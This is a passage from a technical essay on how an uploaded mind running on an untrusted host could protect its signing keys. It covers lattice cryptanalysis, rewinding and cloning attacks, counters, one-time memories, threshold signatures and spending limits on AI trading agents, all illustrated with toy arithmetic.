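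CIRG was less reassuring about the long term. Longer keys are the usual defense against a better attack, but the group found that one way of scaling up the standards would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group also expects others to improve the attack soon. It is unclear whether any improvement will make real keys easier to break. A website that can change its keys next year has reason to keep watching, but Ada's host could exploit such an improvement if it arrived at any point in her life.

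Buterin called the results "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious", according to CryptoPotato. On his reading, they affect BFV and CKKS, two efficient ring-based FHE schemes, but not GSW, a very inefficient one that uses plain LWE. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* reports that in October, before the papers came out, he already saw a good chance that two years of AI mathematics would seriously weaken lattices in practice. He compared this to RSA, whose keys now need nearly 400 bytes instead of 64 because mathematicians found much faster ways to factor numbers.

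Anthropic's other three papers are more reassuring about plain LWE. Some of their results show how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another, which raises confidence because an attack on the first would also have to overcome the second. Anthropic also reported no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured systems, and no better classical attack (one that runs on ordinary computers) on mainstream lattice systems, structured or unstructured. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the model searched, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they spent.

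### Is plain LWE safe?

Plain LWE has weaknesses too, though so far they are slight. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives a classical algorithm that runs in time 2 to the power of roughly n/ln ln n, for some combinations of noise and modulus. The divisor, ln ln n, is about 1.9 when n is a thousand and 2.6 when n is a million, so the exponent still grows almost in proportion to n as keys get longer.

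A month later, Lin and Vasudevan (2026), in *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples*, reached a similar bound by a simpler argument. The main advance in both papers is that the attacker needs barely more noisy equations than there are unknowns. An older algorithm was already about as fast when it had many more equations. The improvement makes little difference to Ada, because every ciphertext in her snapshot supplies another equation and her host has an enormous number of ciphertexts.

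In August 2026, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services made a much more serious claim. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) described a fast quantum algorithm that, combined with earlier results, would break plain LWE as well. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry replied with a theorem against the approach and said they knew of no meaningful way around it. Simon posted a revised version in October, but the three have not withdrawn their theorem. Ada probably shouldn't count plain LWE as broken, but such a flaw would expose both kinds of snapshot at once.

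### What faster puzzle-solving means for obfuscation

Other attacks followed from a surprising result in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in theoretical computer science in which a computer has to decide whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. It held that no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in time 2 to the power of something that grows more slowly than n. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) explains that the new exponent is n divided by the square root of log n, times a factor that grows more slowly than that square root.

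The cryptographer Nigel Smart prompted ChatGPT to apply the same method to lattices. The resulting paper, Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, describes a classical attack on Ring-LWE that depends on a theorem from the new preprints. The basic version applies when the secret consists of 0s and 1s and the noise is small. The attack keeps only the last few bits of each equation and rewrites the problem as a network of true-or-false constraints. The ring's regular pattern keeps this network small enough for the theorem to save time.

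The exponent in the attack's running time is proportional to N/√log N, where N is the product of the number of ring samples, the length of the secret and the number of bits kept. With one sample, a secret of 1,024 bits and noise that can take four values, the attack keeps four bits, so N is 4,096. If the unknown constant in the exponent is 1, the attack takes about 2¹¹⁸² steps, which is slower than trying all 2¹⁰²⁴ secrets. Smart's paper says the attack is not practical.

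It could still have undermined iO. Many iO proofs go through a program's possible inputs one at a time and allow the attacker a tiny advantage at each. These advantages add up, and there are 2⁶⁴ possible 64-bit inputs, so each advantage must be well below 2⁻⁶⁴. Designers therefore often assume subexponential hardness, which means that for some fixed power ε above zero, breaking a key of length n takes at least 2 to the power nᵋ steps. The key length n must then be more than 64², or 4,096, if ε is 0.5, and more than 64⁴, or about 17 million, if ε is 0.25.

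The new classical attacks don't force designers to choose a smaller ε. When n is a million, n to the power 0.5 is 1,000, while n/√log₂ n is about 224,000, so the attacks still take far longer than the assumption requires. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) makes the same point about the new 3-SAT algorithms, which don't save a fixed power.

Anthropic's quantum algorithm is different because its running time is quasi-polynomial, which eventually falls below 2 to the power nᵋ for every ε > 0. If an iO scheme assumes subexponential hardness for the rings the algorithm covers, its proof of security against quantum computers no longer holds. The algorithm doesn't affect proofs that assume subexponential hardness for plain LWE instead. Jain, Lin and Sahai's scheme was never proven secure against quantum computers, since one of its assumptions concerns elliptic curves.

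### Changing the encryption

Ada can protect her future signatures fairly easily. Hash-based signatures rely only on hash functions, which have less mathematical structure to attack. The signatures are larger, however. She could also sign everything with both a hash-based key and a lattice key, and tell Ben to reject anything that lacks either signature. A forger would then have to break both schemes. CIRG recommends such hybrids, as well as systems whose owners can replace an algorithm quickly.

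An encrypted mind has fewer alternatives. Public-key encryption can't be built from hashes alone, and neither can FHE, because any FHE scheme can be turned into public-key encryption. Ada could use GSW with plain LWE, but it encrypts each bit as a large grid of numbers. With a secret of 800 numbers and arithmetic modulo 2³², one encrypted bit would take up about 82 megabytes.

Plain LWE would also deprive Ada of the ring's speed. CKKS often uses rings of 65,536 numbers, for which the Fourier shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about 4,000. If FHE on GPUs slowed by that factor alone, one second of Ada's life would take more than two and a half years on a cluster the size of Colossus, and losing the packing would slow it further. She could probably run a small signing program under plain LWE, but the key in that program is the secret she can most easily replace.

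Layered encryption works well for a file that nobody needs to compute on. Ada could encrypt a backup with two unrelated ciphers, and the host would have to break both. Running her under two layers of FHE would multiply the slowdowns. If each layer made her 20,000 times slower, what normally takes her one second would take nearly 13 years. If both layers used lattices, one discovery might also break both.

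If a better scheme appears while Ada is running, she can move to it without anyone decrypting her. Ben, who holds her old decryption key, encrypts that key under the new scheme and gives the result to the host. The host then runs the old decryption procedure under the new encryption, as in bootstrapping, and gets Ada's current state encrypted only under the new scheme.

This doesn't protect snapshots the host has already taken, which are still encrypted under the old scheme and which the host can keep whatever it promises. Charles Guillemet, technology chief of the hardware-wallet company Ledger, raised the same doubt about ordinary data. CryptoPotato's *Anthropic's Quantum Algorithm Sparks Encryption Fears, But Is There Any Real Threat?* reports his comment that even organisations that are protected today can't be sure nobody will decrypt, decades from now, the data an attacker collects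 today.

An old snapshot could even expose keys that Ada made after it. Suppose the host saves her in 2060, she changes encryption in 2070, and the host breaks the old scheme in 2090. The host can then decrypt the 2060 snapshot, run it, and replay every input it recorded, with the same timing. A computer given the same starting state and inputs produces the same results, so this copy would generate the same signing keys, including any that Ada created after 2070. To prevent this, Ben should send her a new random number in 2070, encrypted only under the new scheme, and she should use it to generate every later key. The host would have recorded that message too, but it couldn't give the copy the number without also breaking the new scheme.

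## What can the host do without reading the key?

Even if one of these defences works and the host never learns that Ada's private key is 7, her signing program still signs whenever she asks it to, and the host controls everything she sees before she asks. The host also decides which saved copy of her to run, and whether to run her at all.

### A false world

Ada gets all her information about the outside world through the host, including, on most machines, the time. Claessens and colleagues list ways a host can deceive a program, including giving wrong answers to its requests and posing as a different host. Suppose the host wants to buy Ada's shares in a company cheaply. It shows her false news reports that the company is collapsing, then an offer at a tenth of the real price. She willingly signs the sale to save what she can, and her signature is valid.

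If Ben signs his letters, the host can't forge them, but it can still hold them back. If Ben advises Ada to sell and then writes an hour later that he was wrong, the host can deliver only the first letter. Numbering the letters would reveal one missing from the middle of the series, but not from the end.

Ada could instead send Ben a new random number and ask him to sign it together with the date and his latest advice. The host can't answer with last week's reply, because that reply contains a different number. But if her random numbers come from her own saved state and the host rewinds her, she picks the same number as before and Ben's old reply matches. She would believe it was still last week. A chip that the host couldn't tamper with would prevent this by supplying random numbers from outside her saved state.

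### Trying until she agrees

Rewinding also lets the host try to persuade an upload as many times as its resources allow. Suppose a swindler who talked to Ada once would have a 0.1% chance of getting her to sign a bad contract. A host could restore her after every refusal, leaving her with no memory of it, and try something different. It would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a thousand attempts and more than a 99% chance within five thousand.

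In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano imagines an attacker who tries a billion inputs on a single snapshot. He doubts that his own caution would be enough, because the attacker needs to catch him off guard only once and can build on that. Saving a snapshot after each success makes this much easier. If the host needs three concessions in a row from Ada, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, getting all three would take about a billion complete conversations. Saving her after each concession and continuing from there reduces this to about three thousand attempts at a single concession.

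The host can also learn things that Ada won't remember telling it. It could bargain with one copy of her over the rent until she revealed that she would pay 40 coins, then restore her to her earlier state and open by demanding 40.

The host can also stop running Ada, and no encryption can prevent that. She wouldn't notice a pause, but she might wake to find that she had missed the deadline for rejecting a contract. The host could also threaten to delete her unless she signed. A backup held by someone else would weaken that threat, but that person could then run a copy of her.

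### When rewinding reveals the key

In some cases, rewinding lets the host calculate the key itself, because it makes Ada's program reuse a one-time number. For her promise to Ben, the one-time number k was 8, the challenge was 5 and the response was 10. Suppose the host saved a snapshot after the program picked 8 but before it read the promise. The host restores the snapshot and shows Ada the same promise with a different date, which she willingly signs too. The new text gives a challenge of 2, so the response is 8 + 2·7 = 22, which is 0 modulo 11.

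As with any reused k, the host can subtract one response from the other to get 10 − 0 = (5 − 2)x modulo 11, so x = 7. The snapshot could have been encrypted throughout, because the host used only the two finished signatures.

The usual fix is to compute k by hashing the private key together with the message. If the host rewinds Ada and she signs the same promise again, she produces the same signature, so the host learns nothing new. If she signs a different promise, k is different too. The specification for Bitcoin's Schnorr signatures recommends this method, with added randomness.

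The repair fails if the host can alter the challenge after the program has calculated k, as in the attack on white-box signing programs. The extra randomness makes such tampering harder, but a host that can rewind Ada may be able to restore the same randomness. Her program should check every signature before releasing it, since a signature made with the wrong challenge will fail the check.

Other secrets need their own fixes. Many ciphers hide a letter by combining it with a stream of random-looking numbers. If the host rewinds Ada and she writes a different letter using the same stream, the host can combine the two encrypted letters to cancel the stream and see where the letters differ. Whatever she does about k, both versions of her promise carry valid signatures, so Ben could present both and ask for twenty coins.

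### Signatures that carry their own limits

Sander and Tschudin used the term "undetachable signature" for their signing function with built-in limits. Any signature the host gets from it includes terms the owner chose in advance. Small numbers are enough to show how the RSA version works.

Suppose Ada has an RSA key whose public numbers are 55 and 3 and whose private number is 27. Raising a number to the power 27 and then to the power 3 gives back the original number modulo 55. She wants to let her host collect its rent for March, up to 20 coins.

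1. On her home computer, before she moves, Ada hashes her terms: "rent for March, at most 20 coins". Suppose the result is 2. She signs it by calculating 2²⁷ modulo 55, which is 18.
2. She takes the 2 and the 18 with her and leaves the 27 behind.
3. In March, the host presents a bill for 15 coins, which hashes to 4. The program calculates 18⁴ modulo 55, which is 36. This is the signature.
4. Ada's bank hashes the terms and the bill to get 2 and 4. It checks that 36³ and 2⁴ are equal modulo 55, and both are 16. It then reads the bill to see whether it meets the terms.

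The host could run the program on a bill for a thousand coins, and the arithmetic would still work, but the bank would see the 20-coin limit and refuse to pay. To make the terms more generous, the host would have to sign a new hash, which requires the 27. The limit therefore protects Ada only if whoever receives the signature reads the terms.

Borselius, Mitchell and Wilson (2002) report in *A pragmatic alternative to undetachable signatures* that Sander and Tschudin's own scheme proved insecure, and say only that the RSA version "appears to be sound". Shi, Zhao and Liu (2015) later published a scheme with a security proof. Forging a signature in it would require solving an elliptic-curve problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could break both this scheme and the RSA version. Boyle, Goldwasser and Ivan (2013), in *Functional Signatures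 and Pseudorandom Functions*, generalised the idea to keys that can sign any message that passes a chosen test.

Borselius and colleagues thought that ordinary signatures could serve much the same purpose. Ada would create a second key pair and use her main key to sign a certificate stating what the second key may sign and when it expires. She would take only the second key to the host. A host that read that key could use it only for what the certificate allowed, and only until the certificate expired. The recipient of a signature has to check three signatures instead of one, which takes very little time.

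Both methods suit a program with a short task better than an upload. Ada can't list in advance every contract she might want to sign over a lifetime, and if she sets broad terms, the host can choose the worst deal those terms allow. In *An Undetachable Threshold Digital Signature Scheme Based on Conic Curves*, Shi and Xiong (2013) propose requiring several agents to sign together so that a single host can't force such a deal. Claessens and colleagues describe a similar weakness in X-Cash, a payment system in which the program carries a signed rule for valuing offers. The host can try several offers before submitting one, to look for the highest price the rule will accept.

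A limit on the total number of payments is even harder to enforce. Suppose Ada's terms allow ten payments. Her program can count them, but the host can restore it to an earlier state where the count is zero. Her bank could keep the count instead, because the host can't reset the bank's records.

### Why a program can't prevent its own copying

An ordinary program's next step depends only on its current state and its inputs. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes two ways for a host to exploit this. The host can rewind the program and supply a different input, or start two copies from the same state and give each a different input. Either way, neither run leaves a trace in the other.

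Suppose Ada's program includes a test meant to stop any copy. The original and the copy start from the same state, so if the host gives them the same inputs, the test stops both or neither. Encrypting or obfuscating the program makes no difference, because a copy of an encrypted file works exactly like the original. Christiano concludes that on classical computers no scheme of this kind can stop a host from running many valid histories.

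To have a single history, Ada needs something outside her program that changes permanently and that the host can't copy or reset.

| Method | What the host can't undo | What Ada has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | A number in a chip that only goes up | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Public ledger | An entry recorded by many computers | That the host can't outvote or outwork those computers |
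| Signed counter | A signature that ties one input to each step | A small device, or a person who does the same job |
| One-of-two devices | A device's choice of which secret to reveal | The devices and their maker, who knows both secrets |
| Quantum secret | A measurement | Quantum physics, the cryptography and the initial set-up |

### Counters and ledgers

When a TEE restarts, it has to load its saved data from the host's disk. *Rollbaccine* (2025) explains that the program can't distinguish an old file supplied by the host from the result of an ordinary crash. Suppose a TEE limits password guesses and stores the count on disk. An attacker can keep guessing without limit by repeatedly crashing the TEE and restoring the old file.

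A monotonic counter, which can only increase, prevents this. Each time the TEE saves Ada, it raises the counter, say from 41 to 42, and writes 42 inside the encrypted file. If the host later supplies the file marked 41, that number doesn't match the counter and the program won't start.

Suitable counters are hard to find. *CRISP* (2024) reports that the counters in some Intel SGX processors were too slow and limited to be practical, and that those in TPM security modules are slow and wear out quickly. A type found in some flash storage is faster and lasts longer. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) says that commercial TEEs rarely offer counters. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) points out that a counter belongs to one machine, so when a program moves, the new machine needs a trustworthy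 way to take over the old value.

Even a working counter may not stop the host from starting two copies from the newest file. The counter reads 42 for both, so both start. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 designs for SGX programs and found 14 vulnerable to such cloning, including three that used counters. SGX stops the host from copying a program's protected memory while it runs. But the host can start the same program several times on one machine, and every copy can decrypt the same saved data.

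Briongos and colleagues had earlier built a detector, CloneBuster, for machines without counters. Copies of a program use the same small part of the processor's cache, a fast temporary memory, and push each other's data out. Each copy times its own memory reads, and a pattern of delays indicates that another copy is running. The detector was very accurate in tests, but it can find only copies on the same machine.

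A counter stops cloning if Ada checks and raises it before acting on each new input. The copy that acts first raises the counter, so the other finds the wrong number and stops. But a chip that wore out after a million changes would last less than twelve days if Ada raised the counter once a second. The counter also needs protection, since an attack that drops memory writes could undo a count kept in ordinary memory.

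A public ledger, such as a blockchain, is a counter that many computers maintain jointly. Of the 72 designs, 11 relied on a trusted outside party to prevent forking, and nine of those used a ledger. Ada could post a hash of her current state and the contract she has been asked to sign, and sign only after the ledger had added several more blocks. If she found a different contract posted for the same state, she would refuse to sign.

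Ada sees the ledger only through the host, which could show her an old version that ended before her other posts. But she would be waiting for new blocks after her own post, and the host would have to produce those itself. That would take an enormous amount of computation on a ledger like Bitcoin's, or the signatures of enough members on a ledger whose members vote on each block. The host might still think it worth doing if Ada owned a great deal.

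Speed is the larger problem, because Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes and waiting for six would take about an hour. Ada could accept that delay for a contract but not for every sentence she hears. Yet if she posts only the contracts she is about to sign, the host can rewind her a thousand times beforehand and let only the copy it persuaded post the contract. To prevent that, something has to record each input before she sees it.

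### One input for each step

Christiano's simplest proposal does this with a small tamper-resistant device that contains a signing key and a counter. When the host submits an input, the device signs it together with the current count, then increases the count by one. The obfuscated controller that advances Ada accepts an input only if the device has signed it with the number of her next step.

Suppose Ada is at step 412 and the host wants to show her a proposal. The device signs the proposal with the number 412 and moves on to 413. Ada refuses. The host restores her to step 412 and rewords the proposal, but the device can now sign only with 413, so the controller rejects the new version. The host kept the first signature, so it can repeat the original step as often as it likes, but it gains nothing because Ada does exactly the same thing each time.

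These repeats also make backups possible. If an honest host loses Ada's latest state, it can start from an old copy and feed in every signed input since then to bring her back to where she stopped. A dishonest host could delete those inputs, and her backups could then never run past the point where they were saved. If Ada wants to copy herself, she gives the copy a second device, whose public key she can check against the maker's signature.

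A trusted person elsewhere could do the device's job, but every new input would then require a round trip to that person. In either arrangement, anyone who obtained the signing key could give Ada as many histories as they wanted.

Christiano also describes a scheme that needs only a simpler device, which holds two secrets and reveals whichever one its user asks for, but never both. The maker gives each device a serial number. One secret is the maker's signature on that number followed by 0, and the other is the maker's signature on that number followed by 1.

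1. Ada's current state names the 100 devices that the host must use for her next step.
2. The host submits an input and names 100 new devices for the step after that.
3. The controller hashes all of this into a string of 100 bits and shows it to the host.
4. The host asks each device for the secret that matches its bit in the string.
5. The controller checks the 100 signatures and advances Ada.

With four devices, one letter might give the string 0110 and another 0011. After the host uses the devices for 0110, the second device has revealed its secret for 1 and will no longer reveal its secret for 0, which the other letter needs.

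The scheme fails if two different inputs give the same string. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings, but a host that can choose both inputs needs only about 2⁵⁰ attempts to find a matching pair, which is feasible on today's hardware if the host can calculate the hash itself. Ada would be safer with 256 devices for each step. Even with 100 devices for each step, one input a second would use up 8.64 million devices a day, so she would have to receive her inputs in large batches.

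### Quantum keys that work once

Cryptographers call a device of this kind a one-time memory. With enough of them, one can build a one-time program, which runs only once, on an input the user chooses. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC₀ Adversaries* (2025) notes that one-time programs are impossible without some such extra assumption. Quantum physics alone isn't enough to build them, but it helps, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one usually changes it.

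*Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (Stambler, 2026) uses this to build a one-time memory from single qubits, or quantum bits. A qubit can store a bit in either of two ways, and reading it the wrong way gives a random answer and destroys the bit. The sender stores some random bits one way and the rest the other way, and hides which are which. A user who reads every qubit the first way gets enough correct bits to unlock one of two messages, but ruins the bits that would unlock the other.

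Stambler proves that a cheater who reads m qubits correctly one way with probability 1 − ε can use the result to guess m bits stored the other way with probability at most 1/2ᵐ plus a term that shrinks with the fourth root of ε. The scheme needs to obfuscate only a very simple program that checks whether a set of values all match. Its security against attackers with limited quantum computers is still partly a conjecture.

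Another approach combines quantum states with ordinary tamper-resistant hardware that doesn't need to keep a record of past queries. According to *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025), this works only if the attacker can't query the hardware with a superposition, a quantum state that combines several possible queries.

Christiano's own quantum scheme needs no trusted device, so the quantum computer can belong to the host. For each of 100 functions, that computer holds a secret, which is a superposition of two inputs that give the same output. Measuring the superposition reveals one input, but the computer can't feasibly find both. Before each step, the controller sends encrypted instructions that turn these secrets into new ones, and requires measurements to prove that the old ones are gone. To let Ada copy herself, the computer would expand the 100 secrets to 400, use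 up 200 in checks and give 100 to each copy.

Christiano gave the idea at least an 85% chance of working, but said an expert would have to fill in the step that changes the secrets. The idea fails against a quantum computer large enough to run Ada's whole home in superposition. Quantum computation is reversible until someone measures the result, so an attacker with such a machine could run her forwards and then backwards and recover the old secret.

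One-shot signatures, which cryptographers first proposed in 2020, might supply the missing step. The private key is a quantum state that is destroyed when it signs a message, so even the person who made the key can't sign a second message with it. Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) explain in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* how this could work as money. A mint signs Alice's public key, and Alice pays Bob by signing Bob's public key. Signing destroys her private key, so she can't pay the same coin to anyone else.

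A similar chain could give Ada a single history. Her state would contain the public key for her next step. To show her a letter, the host would create a new key pair and use the current private key to sign the letter and the new public key together. The controller would check the signature, show Ada the letter and store the new public key. The host couldn't show her a different letter at that step, because the private key needed to sign it would no longer exist. Christiano's warning about running the whole home in superposition would probably apply here too.

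The 2020 proposal's security proof contained an apparently fatal error. Shmueli and Zhandry gave the first construction proven secure under widely studied assumptions, mainly LWE and a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation. Later in 2025, *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* removed the need to sign one bit at a time and made the public key much smaller. *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* (2025) reduced the private key to a number of qubits proportional to the security level, though its proof treats the obfuscated programs as perfect black boxes.

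*A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, June 2026) gives the first complete quantum circuits for making and using such keys. The circuits leave out the obfuscation because it still takes too much computation, and without it a host could read the program's hidden key and forge signatures. Ada would therefore need practical obfuscation for the signatures as well as for her controller. The design also needs a trusted party to run the initial set-up.

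None of these schemes covers a snapshot taken before it was set up. A host that has one could start several copies of Ada and give each its own counter or quantum key, and every copy would have a consistent history from then on. Ben can limit the damage by registering a new signing key for only one of them, but he couldn't tell whether he had picked the Ada who moved in.

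## Can the key be kept where the host has no control?

Ben's server provider can't read his private key because he keeps it on a card in his pocket. Ada could try something similar by keeping her signing key somewhere the host can't reach and sending a request there whenever she wants a signature.

Ada could leave her key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages but never releases its key, in a building the host can't enter. A TEE on another company's server could also hold the key, or she could give it to a human trustee such as Ben. The host could then search every byte of her memory without finding the key. But Ada would have to trust whoever holds it. Ben could sign away her property, lose the key or die. She can reduce that risk by making sure nobody has the whole key.

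### Signing with a split key

In a threshold signature, several machines sign together, and none of them ever holds the whole key. Suppose two machines with different owners hold shares of Ada's 7. Anna's machine has 3 and Carl's has 4. To sign the promise to Ben:

1. Anna's machine picks the one-time number 2 and publishes 2² = 4. Carl's picks 6 and publishes 2⁶, which leaves 18 modulo 23.
2. Anyone can multiply 4 by 18 to get 72, which leaves 3. This is R.
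3. Both machines hash R, the public key and the promise, and get the challenge, 5.
4. Anna's machine computes 2 + 5·3 = 17, which leaves 6 modulo 11. Carl's computes 6 + 5·4 = 26, which leaves 4.
5. Adding 6 and 4 gives the response, 10.

The signature is R = 3 and s = 10, the same as Ada's own machine produced when it had the whole key. Ben checks it in the usual way and can't tell that two machines made it. Each partial response hides a share behind a one-time number, just as the full response hid the 7.

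The two machines can even create the key without Ada. Each picks its own share and publishes 2 raised to that share, in this case 8 and 16. Their product is 128, which is 13 modulo 23, and 13 is Ada's public key. Nobody has ever computed the private key, 7, so no old snapshot can contain it.

This simple version needs both machines every time, so one broken disk would destroy the key. A two-of-three arrangement avoids this by using the key as the constant term of a straight line. If the key is 7 and the line is 7 + 3z modulo 11, the three machines receive the line's values at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the key. With the first two machines' shares, the calculation is 2·10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. To sign, each machine multiplies its own share by its factor (here 2 or −1), so the two never have to assemble the key.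 A single share is equally consistent with all eleven possible keys.

### What FROST adds

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a version of FROST for real use. It protects against a forgery that works on simpler schemes, in which a corrupt machine runs many signing sessions at once and combines the honest machines' responses into a signature on a message they were never given. Each FROST machine picks two one-time numbers instead of one and multiplies one of them by a hash of the message and all participants' published values, so a response made for one message can't be used for another.

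An attacker who controls fewer machines than the threshold can't forge a FROST signature. The attacker could therefore control one machine in a two-of-three arrangement, or four in a five-of-nine arrangement, without being able to forge one. The attacker can also control the coordinator, which passes messages between the machines, so Ada's host could safely do that job. But any machine chosen to sign can block a signature by refusing to take part, and the others would have to start again without it. A large quantum computer could break FROST, as it could ordinary Schnorr signatures.

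The machines must also pick their one-time numbers at random. A lone signer can protect against rewinding by computing the number from the key and the message, but here that would let another machine learn a signer's share. Suppose Anna's machine always uses 2 for this promise. Carl's machine can ask to sign it twice and publish a different value the second time, which changes R and therefore the challenge. Anna's two responses then reveal her share, just as reusing k reveals a whole key. Her share could also leak if she restored her machine from a backup halfway through a signature, so she should delete any unfinished signatures after restoring it.

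### One key or three?

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) offers a way to compare such arrangements. A key is safe if only its owner has it, lost if nobody has it, leaked if both the owner and an attacker have it, and stolen if only the attacker has it. An arrangement fails if the owner can no longer sign or if the attacker can. Loss is a danger as well as theft, and *Phoenix* (2021) cites an estimate that 20% of all mined Bitcoin has been lost.

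A key in the memory of an ordinary host counts as leaked from the start. If three keys are kept elsewhere and each has a 10% chance of being stolen, a two-of-three scheme fails when a thief gets exactly two, with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%, or all three, which adds 0.1%. The table also covers keys with a 5% chance of loss and a 5% chance of leaking. The last row matches Eyal's published results, and the others follow from the same rules.

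| Arrangement | Failure if each outside key has a 10% chance of theft | Failure if each has a 5% chance of loss and 5% of leaking |
|---|---|---|
| One key, on the host | 100% | 100% |
| One key, elsewhere | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three, with one on the host | 19% | 10% |
| Two of three, all elsewhere | 2.8% | 1.45% |

Ada shouldn't keep one of the three shares herself, as the third row shows. The host would read her share and then need only one more, so she could be worse off than if Ben carried a single key.

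These figures assume that the keys fail independently. Eyal leaves joint failures to future work, but Ada could easily face one. A 2% chance of one court order or software flaw exposing all three keys would raise the 2.8% to about 4.7%. Her three trustees should therefore live in different countries and use different software.

### How does the signer know it is Ada?

Signers who each hold part of the key still can't tell whether a request comes from Ada or from her host. The host can read any password or key she uses to identify herself, just as it can when a TEE holds only her signing program. It can also run a copy of her to answer personal questions, and it controls the picture and sound on a video call. Even if Ada makes the request herself, she may be acting on false news from the host.

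Programmers know this problem from SSH, a standard way of logging in to remote computers. An SSH agent is a small program on the user's own machine that holds login keys and signs with them on request. The user can let a remote computer send it requests too. Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol* says that an agent should prevent an attacker from copying the keys but may not prevent them from "stealing use of those keys". Miller advises users not to give this access to any computer they don't fully trust, but Ada would have to give it to her host, the computer she trusts least.

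The Dutch company DigiNotar issued the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and kept its signing keys in a hardware security module in a heavily secured room. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) found that in 2011 an intruder gained full administrative rights on the servers that sent requests to the module. The intruder got the module to sign at least 531 false certificates without needing to extract a key. Someone then used one of the certificates to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

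DigiNotar's staff activated the keys with smartcards, and an inactive key couldn't sign anything. The card for the keys used for retail payments had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. But some servers automatically signed routine lists of cancelled certificates, which required an active key. The intruder had also tampered with the servers' records, so the investigators couldn't rule out further false certificates. Ada's signers should keep their own records and activate her key only when she is likely to need it.

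In Eyal's terms, whatever Ada uses to identify herself has already leaked. Schneier (2022) notes in *A Taxonomy of Access Control* that the four states apply to accounts as well as keys. If three machines sign anything that arrives with her password, the arrangement fails just as surely as keeping a single key on the host, even if the machines protect their key shares well.

Outside signers still limit what the host can do with the key. The host has to request every signature, which leaves a record on a machine it doesn't control, and it can no longer sign once the signers stop answering. The signers can also refuse a request, and Connolly and colleagues recommend that they check what they are signing so that they don't become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages".

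### Limiting the damage

The simplest check is a spending limit. In November 2026, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase added new controls on AI agents that trade for its customers, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* describes a maximum size for each trade, a limit on the total in 24 hours, and a rule that stops trading after a chosen percentage loss. Coinbase enforces these limits on its own servers, and the customer changes them through a separate login that the agent can't use.

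If Ada's signers allow 100 coins a day and Ben reviews her account every 30 days, a hostile host can take at most 3,000 coins between reviews. Rewinding Ada doesn't reset the total, because the signers keep it. However, Ada is both the customer and the agent, which are separate parties at Coinbase, so if she can raise her own limit, the host can raise it in her name. She could let reductions take effect at once but make increases wait a month and require Ben's approval.

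Delays can protect larger payments. They matter most for cryptocurrency, because a bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but an individual has little hope of recovering stolen cryptocurrency. The signers might announce any payment above 100 coins and wait three days, during which Ben could cancel it. He can't rely on asking Ada whether she meant it, because the host carries his question and her answer. He can only judge whether the payment makes sense, and cancel it if he has doubts.

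Ada could go further and require a person to approve every payment. SC Media's *Ledger launches open-source toolkit for secure AI agents* (2026) describes a system where an AI agent drafts cryptocurrency transactions and a human confirms them on a separate device. The agent can't move money even if an attacker takes over its software. This would protect Ada from her host very well, but Ben would effectively become her guardian. She couldn't sign anything without him, and he would need to understand her affairs well enough to spot a bad contract.

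Other copies of Ada might understand them better. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, proposes running several instances of an AI agent on different servers, each with a share of the key, and signing only what they agree on. Three copies of Ada on separate hosts could compare what they were told, so a host that lied to one of them would risk exposure. But the copies would share weaknesses, so a host could keep rewinding its own copy until it found an argument that worked, then try that argument on the others. Running three copies would also let three hosts read her thoughts instead of one host.

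One proposal in the same discussion is for an outside device to sign only if the server proves that it ran the agreed program. Another, from a reply, is to drop the private key, since a blockchain account could accept the proof itself. The host would then have no key to steal. For Ada, though, such proofs would have the same drawbacks as in verifiable FHE.

### Stopping a thief

If the host misuses Ada's password, her signers can cancel it without replacing her signing key, because the host never had that key. Stopping the signers should be easier than restarting them. Miller says an SSH agent should delete all its keys on request, even when it restricts what else the requester may do. Likewise, Ada could let any one of her friends suspend signing, but require several of them to accept a new password. The host could abuse this to stop her signing, but it can already do that by switching her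 off.

Ada might be unable to call for help, since the host can block her messages. Her signers' permission to sign could therefore lapse every month unless Ben renewed it after checking her account. SSH agents have a similar feature, which can delete a key after a set number of seconds.

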